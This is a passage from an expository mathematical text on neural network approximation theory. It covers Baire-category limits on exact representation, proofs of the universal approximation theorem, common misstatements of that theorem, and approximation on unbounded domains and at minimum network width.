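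**The whole class is the union of a sequence of compact sets K₁, K₂, K₃, …, each with empty interior.** For a given activation, a finite list of whole numbers describes an architecture, so all pairs of an architecture and a whole-number bound C on the weights can be put in one infinite list. Each pair gives one of the sets. Every network has finitely many weights, so it satisfies one of the bounds and belongs to one of the sets.

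**Such a union cannot fill the space.** By Baire's theorem, as given in *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024), a countable union of closed sets with empty interior in a complete space also has empty interior. "Countable" means that the sets can be listed. "Complete" means that every sequence whose terms eventually stay arbitrarily close together has a limit in the space. The continuous functions on [0, 1] are complete in the uniform distance because a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous.

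The proof constructs a function that lies in none of the sets K₁, K₂, K₃, …. It starts with any ball. Since K₁ does not fill this ball, the ball contains some function outside K₁, and since K₁ is closed, a small enough ball around that function misses K₁. Inside this second ball is a third that misses K₂, inside the third is a fourth that misses K₃, and so on. Each ball includes its boundary and has at most half the radius of the previous one. The centres therefore converge to a continuous function that lies in every ball, so it belongs to none of the sets and no network in the class computes it. Since the first ball was arbitrary, there are such functions arbitrarily close to every continuous function.

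Completeness is essential here. The space of rational numbers is a countable union of single points, each of them closed and with empty interior in that space. A sequence of shrinking intervals that avoid each rational in turn would lead to an irrational number, which the space does not contain.

Mathematicians call a countable union of sets whose closures have empty interior "meagre". The class is meagre, so in this topological sense most continuous functions lie outside it. *A General Method for Proving Networks Universal Approximation Property* (2025) uses Baire's theorem in the same space to show that the functions outside a meagre set are dense. But a meagre set can still have high probability. Some meagre sets of numbers between 0 and 1 have total length 1, so a number chosen at random from that interval would almost certainly belong to them. We therefore can't use the theorem to infer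 how likely a function from a practical problem is to lie outside the class.

The activation also has to be fixed in advance. If it could depend on the target f, a single neuron with activation f, weight 1 and bias 0 would compute f exactly.

### Polynomials have the same gap

A class can be both meagre and dense, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers. Polynomials are the classical example for functions. The polynomials with degree at most n and coefficients between −C and C form a compact set, so the class of all polynomials is meagre by the same Baire argument that applies to networks. Weierstrass's theorem of 1885 shows that it is also dense.

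Take the function |x − ½| on [0, 1]. Because of its corner at ½, no polynomial equals it, but a simple recipe gives polynomials that converge to it. Put u = 2x − 1, which runs from −1 to 1, start with p₀ = 0, and repeat

pₙ₊₁ = pₙ + (u² − pₙ²)/2

The first two results are u²/2 and u² − u⁴/8. Wherever pₙ is smaller than |u|, the added term is positive. Rearranging the formula shows how the error changes:

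|u| − pₙ₊₁ = (|u| − pₙ)·(1 − (|u| + pₙ)/2)

The last factor lies between 0 and 1 − |u|/2, so the error never becomes negative and, after n steps, is at most |u|·(1 − |u|/2)ⁿ. This bound is less than 2/n for every u. Since |x − ½| = |u|/2, the polynomial pₙ/2 is within 1/n of |x − ½| on the whole interval.

The polynomials in this example are all smooth, but their limit has a corner. This is the reverse of the x² example, where ReLU networks with corners converge to a smooth function.

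ReLU networks can also approximate every polynomial, because multiplication reduces to squaring:

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2

If we replace the three squares with suitably rescaled approximations, we get a network that approximately multiplies two numbers from a bounded range. In Yarotsky's version, the number of neurons grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/ε, and the output is exactly zero whenever one of the inputs is zero, so the approximation is exact on that part of the domain. By repeating multiplication and addition, networks can approximate any polynomial. Polynomials can approximate every continuous function on [0, 1] by Weierstrass's theorem, so these networks can too. This is a first case of the universal approximation theorem.

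Density does not guarantee fast convergence. For any sequence of positive numbers that decreases to zero, however slowly, there is a continuous function whose distance from the polynomials of degree n is at least the n-th number in the sequence. Almira (2018), in *Negative results for approximation using single layer and multilayer feedforward neural networks*, similarly proves that some continuous targets are arbitrarily hard to approximate with networks that have one hidden layer, at least two inputs and any continuous activation. The rapid convergence to x² comes from the special structure of x².

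### More neurons or larger weights

Compactness also limits how a sequence of networks can converge to a function outside the class. Suppose the activation is continuous, no network in the sequence has more than 1,000 neurons, and no weight or bias exceeds 1,000 in size. With the number of inputs and outputs fixed, only finitely many architectures have at most 1,000 neurons, and each contributes a compact set of functions. A finite union of compact sets is compact, so some network within these bounds computes the limit. The same argument works for any other pair of bounds. The sequence can therefore converge to a function outside the class only if the number of neurons or the size of the weights or biases grows without bound.

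A uniform limit of polynomials of degree at most n on [0, 1] is also a polynomial of degree at most n, even without a bound on the coefficients. A limit of polynomials can therefore leave the class only if the degrees grow, whereas a limit of neural networks can leave its class through growing weights alone.

Both sequences of networks for x² add neurons while keeping their weights bounded. In the network that joins N + 1 points, no weight or bias exceeds 1, and the output weights shrink as N grows. In the three-neuron-wide version of Yarotsky's construction, no weight or bias exceeds 4.

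ReLU networks of unlimited size never need large weights. Four copies of a neuron, each with output weight 1, have the same effect as one neuron with output weight 4, and extra neurons and layers can replace other large weights and biases in a similar way. *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Nagler, 2026) shows that keeping weights small need not make approximation less efficient. The theorem concerns functions of D variables on the unit cube whose derivatives up to order s are, roughly speaking, at most 1 in size. Networks with width of order N, depth of order L and no weight above 1 approximate all of these functions with a uniform error of order (N²L² log N)^(−s/D). Allowing weights as large as a fixed power of N would not improve this rate.

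If the architecture is fixed, a sequence of networks can have a limit outside the class only if the weights grow without bound. The steepening ramps, for example, converge to a jump in the mean distance. *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property* (2026) shows that even a continuous target can lack a closest network of a given architecture.

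## The universal approximation theorem and its proof

Deep ReLU networks can approximate every continuous function on [0, 1] because they can approximate multiplication and therefore every polynomial. The universal approximation theorem extends this result to networks with any number of inputs, almost any activation function, and only one hidden layer.

Let σ be a continuous activation function that is not a polynomial. Then for every number of inputs d, every compact set K of inputs, every continuous function f on K and every tolerance ε > 0, there are a width r, weights w₁, …, wᵣ, biases b₁, …, bᵣ and output weights c₁, …, cᵣ such that

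|f(x) − c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) − … − cᵣσ(wᵣ·x + bᵣ)| < ε for every x in K.

Here x and each wⱼ are lists of d numbers. The activation σ is chosen first, so the same σ has to work for every target. The width and weights are chosen last, so they can depend on all the earlier choices, including ε. In other words, the class M(σ) of networks with one hidden layer of any width is dense in the continuous functions on K, in the uniform distance.

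The theorem requires a compact domain because approximation can fail without one. For example, ReLU networks cannot approximate x² uniformly on the whole real line. The target must be continuous because every uniform limit of the networks is continuous. The width and the size of the weights cannot both have fixed upper limits, because the networks within those limits would form a compact set of functions, which cannot be dense in the space of continuous functions.

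### From S-shaped activations to the exact condition

Three papers published in 1989 proved the theorem for S-shaped activations. Funahashi, in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, assumed that σ is continuous, bounded, increasing and not constant. Cybenko, in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, assumed that σ is continuous and sigmoidal, meaning that σ(t) approaches 1 as t goes to infinity and 0 as t goes to minus infinity. Hornik and colleagues assumed the same limits and required σ never to decrease, but allowed it to be discontinuous. The journals received all three papers between May and October 1988.

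The three proofs are quite different. Funahashi started from a formula by Irie and Miyake that expresses f as an integral over infinitely many neurons, and replaced the integral with a finite sum. The formula requires an activation with a finite area under its graph, which a sigmoidal function σ does not have. Funahashi therefore used the difference of two shifted copies, σ(t + a) − σ(t − a), which is a bump.

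Hornik and colleagues used the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which generalizes Weierstrass's theorem. It applies to any family of continuous functions on a compact set that contains all sums, products and constant multiples of its members. Such a family is dense if some member is nonzero at each point and, for any two points, some member takes different values at them.

Sutherland's lecture notes *Universal Approximation* (2025) give a short version of this approach. The proof starts with networks whose activation is the exponential function. The product of two such networks is also an exponential network, since e^(v·x) · e^(w·x) = e^((v+w)·x), and the other conditions are easy to check. Exponential networks are therefore dense. Each exponential neuron depends on a single number, w·x, so the remaining step is to approximate a function of one variable with sigmoidal neurons.

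Later proofs assumed less about the activation function σ. Hornik (1991) assumed only that σ is continuous, bounded and not constant. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) then proved that networks with one hidden layer and a continuous σ are dense if and only if σ is not a polynomial. Their theorem also covers many discontinuous activations, as long as σ is bounded on every bounded interval and its discontinuities are not too widespread.

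### Why polynomial activations fail

If σ is a polynomial of degree k, then σ(w·x + b) is a polynomial in x of degree at most k. Adding neurons never raises the degree, so a network with one hidden layer of any width is also a polynomial of degree at most k. These polynomials form a closed class, so every function outside it is a positive distance from it.

A network with one hidden layer and activation σ(t) = t² computes a polynomial of degree at most 2, however many neurons it has. On [−1, 1], no such network approximates x³ better than the line ¾x, whose maximum error is ¼. The difference x³ − ¾x equals −¼, ¼, −¼ and ¼ at the points −1, −½, ½ and 1. If some polynomial q of degree at most 2 were closer to x³, then q − ¾x would be negative, positive, negative and positive at those four points. It would change sign three times, but a polynomial of degree at most 2 can change sign at most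 twice.

Adding a fixed number of layers does not help, since a network with L layers computes a polynomial of degree at most kᴸ. Petersen and Zech prove that the criterion is the same for every fixed depth. But if the depth is unlimited, polynomial activations can work, as Sutherland notes for deep, narrow networks. For example, squaring neurons can multiply two numbers exactly, because multiplication reduces to squaring. They can also pass a number on unchanged, because x = ((x + 1)² − x² − 1)/2. Deep squaring networks can therefore compute every polynomial exactly. They compute only polynomials, but these are dense in the continuous functions on a compact set, so the networks can approximate any such function arbitrarily well.

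The biases are as necessary as the shape of the activation. Leshno and colleagues give the example σ(t) = sin t. Without biases, every network is a sum of terms c·sin(wx), so it equals 0 at x = 0, where cos x equals 1. Its maximum error in approximating cos x on [−1, 1] is therefore at least 1. With a bias, one neuron represents cos x exactly, since sin(x + π/2) = cos x.

Biases are easy to leave out by accident. Sutherland's notes state the theorem for continuous sigmoidal activations with terms of the form σ(w·x). Without biases, the theorem is false for the most common sigmoidal function, the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), unless one of the inputs is always 1. Since σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, any network h without biases has a constant sum h(x) + h(−x). For the target f(x) = x², f(x) + f(−x) is 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, so the network's error is at least ½ at one or more of the points 0,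 1 and −1.

### A proof by contradiction

Cybenko's proof depends on a kind of test that can show that a class is not dense. For straight lines on [0, 1], one such test is to calculate

h(0) − 2h(½) + h(1).

The expression f(0) − 2f(½) + f(1) is 0 for every straight line f, because a line's value at the midpoint is the average of its values at the ends. For f(x) = x², it is 0 − ½ + 1 = ½. Changing a function by at most ε everywhere on [0, 1] changes the expression by at most 4ε, so every straight line differs from x² by at least 1/8 somewhere on that interval.

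A signed measure μ generalizes the test. It assigns positive and negative weight to the set of inputs, either concentrated at points or spread out, and the integral ∫h dμ adds up the values of h with those weights. In the example, μ has weight 1 at 0, weight −2 at ½ and weight 1 at 1.

Now suppose that the networks with a continuous sigmoidal activation σ are not dense in the continuous functions on the unit cube. Sums and multiples of networks in M(σ) are again in M(σ), so the closure of the class is a linear space, much like a plane through the origin in three dimensions. For such a plane there is always a nonzero vector at right angles to everything in it. In the same way, there is a nonzero signed measure μ that gives zero for every function in the closure. (The Hahn–Banach theorem provides a linear test that vanishes on the closure, and the Riesz representation theorem shows that the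 test is integration against a signed measure.) In particular,

∫σ(w·x + b) dμ = 0 for every w and every b.

The rest of the proof shows that this is impossible.

Start by making the neuron steeper. For any numbers λ and s, the function σ(λ(w·x + b) + s) is also a neuron, so μ gives zero for it. As λ grows, this neuron approaches 1 wherever w·x + b is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. On the boundary, where w·x + b = 0, it always equals σ(s). The neurons stay bounded, so their integrals converge to the integral of the limit. Writing H for the positive side and P for the boundary, we get

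μ(H) + σ(s)·μ(P) = 0 for every s.

As s goes to minus infinity, σ(s) goes to zero, so μ(H) = 0. Letting s go to infinity then gives μ(P) = 0. The total weight on one side of any flat cut through the cube is therefore zero.

If μ had only positive weight, the proof would end here, because the whole cube lies on one side of some cut, but positive and negative weights can cancel. We therefore consider the slab between two parallel cuts. It also has total weight zero, since it is one half-space with another removed. The integral against μ is then zero for every staircase function of w·x, which is constant on each of finitely many parallel slabs. Staircases with narrow enough steps come uniformly close to cos(w·x) and sin(w·x) on the cube, so the integrals of these waves against μ are also zero, in every direction and at every frequency.

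If every such wave integrates to zero against a measure μ, then μ is zero. Cybenko deduces this from Fourier analysis, but it also follows from the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. The product of two waves is a sum of waves, for example cos u · cos v = ½cos(u + v) + ½cos(u − v), so the theorem implies that sums of waves are dense in the continuous functions. Every continuous function therefore integrates to zero against μ, which contradicts the choice of a nonzero μ.

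This proof cannot show that a network equals f. If every network has zero integral against a signed measure, so does every uniform limit of networks, so tests of this kind cannot distinguish a class from its closure. Cybenko writes that requiring exact representation "is asking for too much". The proof also doesn't give the weights or the width needed for a particular tolerance. Cybenko offers only a suspicion about size, that most problems "will require astronomical numbers of terms".

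### A proof from difference quotients

Leshno and colleagues proved the theorem by getting polynomials as limits of networks. Suppose first that there is one input and that σ has derivatives of every order. Change a neuron's weight from 0 to a small number h and divide the change in its output by h:

(σ(hx + b) − σ(b))/h

The network (σ(hx + b) − σ(b))/h has two neurons, the second with input weight 0. As h approaches 0, the network approaches the derivative of σ(wx + b) with respect to w at w = 0, which is x·σ′(b). By Taylor's theorem, the gap is at most |h|x²/2 times the largest value of |σ″| between b and b + hx, so it shrinks to 0 uniformly on any bounded interval. If σ′(b) is not zero, dividing the network by σ′(b) gives a sequence of networks that converges to x.

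Second differences give x² in the same way:

(σ(hx + b) − 2σ(b) + σ(−hx + b))/h² approaches x²·σ″(b).

An activation for which this works well is softplus, σ(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ), a smooth curve that stays close to ReLU. At b = 0 its second derivative is ¼, so we multiply by 4:

(4/h²)·(σ(hx) + σ(−hx) − 2·ln 2)

| h | Output weight 4/h² | Largest error for x² on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.039 |
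| 0.1 | 400 | 0.00042 |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | 0.0000042 |

Two neurons and a constant are enough for every row of the table, but no softplus network of any size equals x² exactly on an interval. As with tanh, equality on an interval would imply equality on the whole line, which is impossible because x² grows faster than any softplus network.

For higher powers, a k-th difference uses k + 1 neurons and converges to xᵏ times the k-th derivative of σ at b. This gives xᵏ if the derivative is nonzero at some b. Such a b exists because σ is not a polynomial, and a function whose k-th derivative is zero everywhere is a polynomial of degree less than k. This is the only step that requires σ not to be a polynomial.

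The closure of the class therefore contains 1, x, x² and every higher power, along with their sums and multiples, so it contains every polynomial. By Weierstrass's theorem, some polynomial is within ε/2 of the target f on the given interval. Some network is within ε/2 of that polynomial, so it is within ε of f.

The proof combines the two ways in which a sequence of networks can converge to a function outside its class. For any one polynomial, the number of neurons stays fixed, and the output weights grow without bound as the approximation improves. More neurons are needed only when a smaller tolerance for f requires a polynomial of higher degree.

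With several inputs, the same argument gives powers of weighted sums, (w·x)ᵏ, which are enough to build every polynomial in those inputs. For example, xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Petersen and Zech prove the general case and then apply the Stone–Weierstrass theorem to polynomials in d variables.

The remaining difficulty is that many activations are not smooth. ReLU has no derivative at 0, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else, so second differences at a fixed b give nothing. Leshno and colleagues therefore smooth the activation first. They replace σ(t) with a weighted average of shifted copies,

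σ̃(t) = ∫σ(t − y)φ(y) dy,

where φ is a smooth function that is zero outside some bounded interval. A finite sum that approximates this integral is a sum of neurons with different biases, and such sums converge uniformly to σ̃ on every bounded interval. So σ̃ is in the closure, and so is every network with σ̃ as its activation.

Averaging ReLU symmetrically over shifts of up to 0.1 rounds off its corner. The resulting function σ̃(t) equals 0 when t < −0.1 and t when t > 0.1, with a smooth curve in between. It is not a polynomial, because a polynomial that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. The difference-quotient argument therefore applies to σ̃.

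For a general σ, the proof has to rule out the possibility that the convolution σ ∗ φ is a polynomial for every φ. Leshno and colleagues use Baire's theorem to show that the degrees of these polynomials would then have a common upper bound. They deduce that σ itself would be a polynomial except on a set of measure zero.

Each stage of this proof takes a limit. Sums of neurons converge to a smoothed activation, difference quotients converge to powers, and polynomials converge to f. Like Cybenko's proof, it shows that f is in the closure of the class, but it does not determine whether any network equals f.

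### Common misstatements

The theorem says that neural networks can approximate any continuous function, though people often summarize it as saying that they can represent any continuous function. The original papers distinguished the two. Funahashi remarked, just before stating the theorem, that networks with an analytic activation are analytic and so cannot represent all continuous functions exactly. Hornik and colleagues claimed exact representation only on finite sets of inputs. Over the real numbers, the Baire argument rules out exact representation of all continuous functions for any fixed continuous activation.

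The universal approximation theorem guarantees that neural networks can approximate any continuous function, not that they can compute any function exactly. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, explains that the network only approximates the function and that the function must be continuous. It still concludes that the answer to whether a network can compute a particular function is always "yes". That is false for x² on an interval, which a ReLU network can approximate but not compute exactly.

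Even when the verb is right, the word "any" needs care. The title of Leshno and colleagues' paper refers to approximating "any function", but the theorem covers continuous functions. Approximating a larger class of functions requires a weaker distance. Hornik and colleagues prove a result for all measurable functions, which include practically every function that comes up in applications. They count two functions as close if the probability that they differ by more than ε at a random input is less than ε. Under this definition, as with the mean distance, a steep continuous ramp can be close to a jump.

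Cybenko makes the same point for classification. If we divide the cube into finitely many regions and number them, some network comes within ε of the right number everywhere except on a set of volume less than ε. The theorem does not restrict where in the cube that set lies.

Hornik writes in his abstract that continuous mappings "can be learned uniformly over compact input sets". "Learned" is the wrong word, because neither proof involves data or a training procedure. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

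A subtler mistake is to reverse the order of the quantifiers. Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, quotes the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville: "there exists a neural network large enough to achieve any degree of accuracy". Taken literally, this means that a single network meets every tolerance and so represents the function exactly. The theorem guarantees only that each tolerance has a network that meets it, so "any" should be "a given".

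Ismailov objects to such sentences for a different reason. Many authors infer from the theorem that greater accuracy necessarily requires more neurons, but the theorem only allows the width to depend on ε and does not prove that it must.

With one input and a specially built activation, a single neuron is enough for every continuous target and every tolerance. The construction uses the fact that all polynomials with rational coefficients can be put in one infinite list p₁, p₂, p₃, …. Define σ so that its graph between 1 and 2 is a copy of p₁ on [0, 1], its graph between 3 and 4 is a copy of p₂, and so on, and join the copies smoothly. Then

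σ(x + 2m − 1) = pₘ(x) for x between 0 and 1.

To approximate f on [0, 1], we choose a polynomial in the list within ε of f and set the bias to 2m − 1, where m is the polynomial's position in the list. If the polynomial is the millionth, the bias is 1,999,999. If no such neuron equals f exactly and the input weight stays at 1, the biases must grow without bound as ε shrinks to 0. This is the case for most continuous functions, since the Baire argument applies to this activation too. Ismailov also describes a version in which σ is sigmoidal and almost monotone.

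With two or more inputs, a network with one hidden layer and a fixed number of neurons cannot approximate every continuous function arbitrarily well. For example, a single neuron σ(w·x + b) is constant along every line perpendicular to w. Take the target x² + y² on the disc of radius 1. On the line through the centre perpendicular to w, the target is 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge, but the neuron has the same value at both, so its error is at least ½ whatever σ is. Ismailov cites a proof of the general result for any fixed number of neurons and any continuous activation. With two hidden layers, a fixed number of neurons is enough if the activation is specially built.

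For ordinary activations, the usual warning about network size can still be correct. For example, ReLU networks with one hidden layer need more neurons to get closer to x². This follows from the shape of ReLU, not from the universal approximation theorem. Petersen and Zech add that no practical algorithm could efficiently find the right weights for a specially built activation, because the activation already contains an approximation to every target and the algorithm would still have to search for the right one.

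Sutherland quotes the most sweeping version of the claim, "Neural networks can do anything!!", and replies that it is just as true of decision trees, which choose an output by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. Large enough trees can approximate any continuous function on a cube to any accuracy by dividing the cube into small boxes and giving a constant output on each. Polynomials can also approximate all of these functions to any accuracy, so universal approximation does not set neural networks apart from these older methods.

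## When a function outside the class cannot be approximated either

A network with one hidden layer and the activation t² always computes a polynomial of degree at most 2. Every limit of such networks is also a polynomial of degree at most 2, so they can neither represent x³ on [0, 1] nor approximate it arbitrarily well. ReLU networks cannot represent x² on [0, 1] either, because each computes a function with finitely many straight pieces, but they can approximate it arbitrarily well because their limits need not have that property.

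This suggests a general test. Suppose every network in a class has some property that the target f lacks, so f is outside the class. If every limit of functions with the property also has it, then no sequence of networks converges to f, so f is a positive distance from the class and cannot be approximated arbitrarily well. If limits can lose the property, the test is inconclusive, since some other property may still prevent approximation.

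Whether a function outside the class can be approximated depends on how distance is measured. On a bounded interval, more functions are limits under the mean distance than under the uniform distance, so fewer properties of the class are preserved in the limit.

### Which properties survive

Suppose every network in a class computes a nondecreasing function, but f falls by δ > 0 between two points a < b. Every network h in the class has h(a) ≤ h(b), so its error is at least δ/2 at one of the two points.

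Symmetry can prevent approximation in much the same way. If every network h in the class satisfies h(x, y) = h(y, x), then each network has the same output at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The target x − y equals 1 at (1, 0) and −1 at (0, 1), so every network has an error of at least 1 at one of these points.

A function h with Lipschitz bound L satisfies |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L·|x − y|, which limits how fast it can change. If every network in a class satisfies this with L = 1, none rises by more than 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. The target 3x rises by 3, so every network in the class misses it by at least 1 at x = 0 or x = 1.

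All three properties consist of equations, or inequalities with ≤, between the outputs at two inputs. If the outputs converge, the limit satisfies the same relations. The limit also has these properties when convergence is measured by the mean distance, provided we may change its values on a set of inputs with zero volume.

The Lipschitz bound has to be the same for the whole class. Every ReLU network has some Lipschitz bound, as Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2025) note in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*, but different networks can have different bounds. The graph of √x is vertical at 0, so no ReLU network equals √x on [0, 1]. Joining the points of the graph at 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on gives a ReLU network with a largest error of 1/(4√N), whose first piece has slope √N. As N grows, the error goes to zero and the Lipschitz bound to infinity. (The number of straight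 pieces behaves in the same way.)

Analyticity does not survive. Two softplus neurons compute

(ln(1 + eⁿˣ) + ln(1 + e⁻ⁿˣ))/n,

which is analytic for every n and differs from |x| by at most (2 ln 2)/n. With n = 100, the largest error is about 0.014.

Some classes of analytic networks cannot approximate |x|. Networks with one input and a single tanh neuron in each layer are analytic, but they are monotone, meaning that each one either never decreases or never increases. On [−1, 1], |x| falls by 1 and then rises by 1, so every such network is off by at least ½ somewhere on that interval.

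Injectivity can also be lost in the limit. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The functions x/n are injective on [0, 1], but they converge to the zero function, which is not injective. However, a continuous injective function on an interval is monotone, so every limit of such functions is monotone too. With more inputs and outputs, the properties that limits of injective functions retain are harder to describe, but they determine how narrow a deep network can be.

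### Jumps and rare errors

Let the target on [−1, 1] be 0 for x < 0 and 1 for x ≥ 0. A continuous network has almost the same output just to the left of 0 as at 0, while the target differs by 1. The uniform distance between the target and any continuous network is therefore at least ½, whatever the network's size, and the constant function ½ attains this bound.

A jump is easy to approximate in the mean distance. The ramp ReLU(100x) − ReLU(100x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.01 and equals the target everywhere else. The gap between them is a triangle of width 0.01 and height 1, so the mean error (p = 1) is 0.005, and steeper ramps bring it as close to zero as we like.

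The mean error can be small even when the error at some points is much larger. Adding a spike of height n over an interval of length 1/n³ to any network takes only three more ReLU neurons. The spike's mean distance from zero is 1/(2n²) for p = 1 and 1/√(3n) for p = 2. Both go to zero as n grows, while the spike's height goes to infinity.

A small mean error guarantees that large errors are rare. If the mean error for p = 1 on an interval of length 1 is 0.001, the error can exceed 0.1 on at most 1% of the interval, but that 1% could be anywhere. With many inputs, even an important region can have a tiny volume. In the unit cube with ten inputs, a smaller cube of side 0.1 has volume 10⁻¹⁰, so an error of 1 throughout it adds only 10⁻¹⁰ to the mean. If all the inputs used in practice come from the small cube, the network is wrong on every one of them. A bound on the mean error is informative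 only if the average weights inputs roughly in proportion to how often they occur.

### Unbounded inputs

ReLU networks can approximate sin x to any accuracy on every bounded interval, but not on the whole real line. Far enough to the right, a ReLU network with one input is a straight line ax + b. If a is not zero, the network's error grows without bound. If a is zero, the network is constant there while sin x keeps returning to 1 and −1, so the error somewhere is at least 1, which is the maximum error of the zero function.

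To approximate the sine on [−1000, 1000] with an error below 1, a network must be positive at every peak and negative at every trough. This takes more than 600 straight pieces, and doubling the length of the interval about doubles that number.

Neural networks cannot uniformly approximate sin x or eˣ on the whole real line unless the activation is specially tailored to the function, according to *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (van Nuland, 2023). But networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function that tends to 0 far from the origin, uniformly over the whole space. This holds for any number of inputs and for ReLU, tanh and most other common activations.

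With two or more inputs, the result is surprising, because each neuron is constant along lines perpendicular to w, and the only network with one hidden layer that tends to 0 in every direction is the zero function. In the plane, three ReLU neurons can form a ridge that has height 1 along a line through the origin, falls to 0 at distance 1 on either side, and extends infinitely along the line. The average of N such ridges in equally spaced directions has height 1 at the origin, where they all overlap. Far from the origin the ridges no longer overlap, so the average is at most 1/N. As N grows, these averages converge uniformly to a function that does tend to 0 in every direction. The general proof by van Nuland uses averages of this kind.

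On an unbounded domain, uniform closeness no longer guarantees closeness in the mean, measured by L^p distance. The volume under an endless ridge is infinite, and van Nuland proves that, with two or more inputs, every nonzero network with one hidden layer is infinitely far from zero in L^p distance. For example, networks with one hidden layer can uniformly approximate a cone of height 1 over the unit disc, extended by 0 to the rest of the plane, to any accuracy. But every such network except the zero function is infinitely far from the cone in L^p distance.

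Depth can also matter more on an unbounded domain. Let s(x) be a continuous function that is 0 for x ≤ 0 and 1 for x ≥ 1. The product s(x)·s(y) is a smoothed version of the logical operation AND. If the activation is sigmoidal, networks with two hidden layers can approximate this product uniformly on the whole plane, but van Nuland shows that every network with one hidden layer has a uniform error of at least ¼.

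We can see why by following one neuron away from the origin in two opposite directions. Unless these are perpendicular to w, the activation tends to 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, so the two limits always add up to 1. For a network with one hidden layer, the sum of the two limits is likewise the same for all but finitely many directions. But the limits of the smoothed AND add up to 1 + 0 = 1 in directions near (1, 1) and to 0 + 0 = 0 in directions near (1, −1). The network's sum must therefore be wrong by at least ½ in one of these cases, so at least one of its limits is wrong by at least ¼. Multiplying the target by 40 raises this bound to 10. On any bounded square, one hidden layer is enough again.

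Bournez and colleagues give an example in which only one input is unbounded. The target returns x when a switch y is 0 and 2x when y is 1. For x between 0 and R, the network x + ReLU(x + Ry − R) computes the target exactly. If x can be any positive number, the output must change by x as y goes from 0 to 1. For large enough x, this change exceeds the Lipschitz bound of any given ReLU network, so every such network has unbounded error.

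### Close values with different slopes

A single neuron with a sine activation can compute sin(n²x)/n. This function never exceeds 1/n in size, so it converges uniformly to zero as n grows. Its slope is n·cos(n²x), which equals n at x = 0. With n = 100, the function stays within 0.01 of zero everywhere, but its slope reaches 100.

Because differential equations involve derivatives, this matters to people who use networks to solve them. They can measure error in a Sobolev distance, which includes differences in derivatives as well as in values. In *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026) refer to approximation theorems in Sobolev distances for tanh networks with one hidden layer.

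ReLU networks can approximate the values and slopes of x² on [0, 1] arbitrarily well, but not its second derivative. A network that joins N + 1 equally spaced points of the parabola has the right slope to within 1/N, except at the bends, where it has no slope. The second derivative of any ReLU network is 0 wherever it exists, while that of x² is 2, so the error is always 2. Similarly, tanh networks can't approximate the slope of |x| near 0, where it jumps from −1 to 1. A tanh network's slope is continuous, so its error near 0 is at least 1 or arbitrarily close to 1, however closely the network approximates the values of |x|.

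### How narrow a deep network can be

The universal approximation theorem fixes the depth and leaves the width unlimited, but we can also fix the width and leave the depth unlimited. The smallest width that allows a class to approximate every target depends on the number of inputs dₓ, the number of outputs d_y, the distance and the domain.

ReLU networks with one input, one output and one neuron per layer are monotone, and so are their leaky ReLU counterparts. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small positive factor instead of replacing them with zero. *Achieve the Minimum Width of Neural Networks for Universal Approximation* (2022) uses this monotonicity to show that width 1 is not enough to approximate x² on [−1, 1], even in the mean distance. The uniform error is at least ½, and the mean error for p = 1 is at least 8/27.

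Consider networks with two inputs, one output and hidden layers of width 2. Suppose first that the activation is continuous and strictly increasing, and that the weight matrix of each hidden layer is invertible. The hidden layers then map the plane into itself injectively. This map sends a disc to the region enclosed by the image of its rim. The output is a weighted sum of two numbers, so its maximum over that region occurs on the boundary. The network's value at the centre of the disc therefore cannot exceed its largest value on the rim.

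This inequality still holds after taking uniform limits, so it also applies to ReLU networks of width 2, because tiny changes to the weights and the activation make any such network injective. The target 1 − x² − y² is 1 at the centre of the unit disc and 0 on the rim, so the error is at least ½. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) gives a topological proof that networks with d inputs, one output and any continuous monotone activation need width at least d + 1. For ReLU, Hanin and Sellke had proved in 2017 that width d + 1 is necessary and sufficient.

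Width 2 is enough to approximate this target if error is measured by the mean distance. The network's output can be high at the centre if a thin strip of high values connects the centre to the rim, and a thin enough strip adds almost nothing to the mean error.

**A network with one input and two outputs** draws a curve in the plane. *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* (Kim, Min and Park, 2023) uses a target curve that crosses itself. As x goes from 0 to ⅓, the target moves along a horizontal line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). As x goes from ⅔ to 1, it moves up a vertical line from (0, −1) to (0, 1). Any continuous curve whose coordinates stay within ⅓ of the target's must also cross itself. An injective network of width 2 never visits the same point twice, so its error must be greater than ⅓. ReLU networks of width 2 are limits of injective networks.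 Their curves can touch themselves but cannot cross themselves as the target does, so their error is at least ⅓.

The approximating curve can still get arbitrarily close to the target in the mean distance. It moves up the vertical line until it almost reaches the horizontal one, goes around the free end at (1, 0) within a tiny interval of x, and continues on the other side. The error is large during the detour, but the detour adds almost nothing to the average. In *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2020) were the first to show that width 2 is enough here in the mean distance but not in the uniform distance. They used a different curve, which every ReLU network of width 2 misses by more than 1/100.

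The general construction for the mean distance packs all the inputs into one number. Park and colleagues' method uses binary digits, but in decimal it would, for example, round the inputs 0.3712 and 0.8259 down to 0.37 and 0.82 and store them as 0.3782. The next part of the network maps each of the 10,000 possible codes to a code for the desired outputs, and the last part unpacks that code into the outputs. Earlier constructions needed a width of at least dₓ + d_y because they carried all the inputs and all the outputs through every layer. With packing, the network never has to hold both at once.

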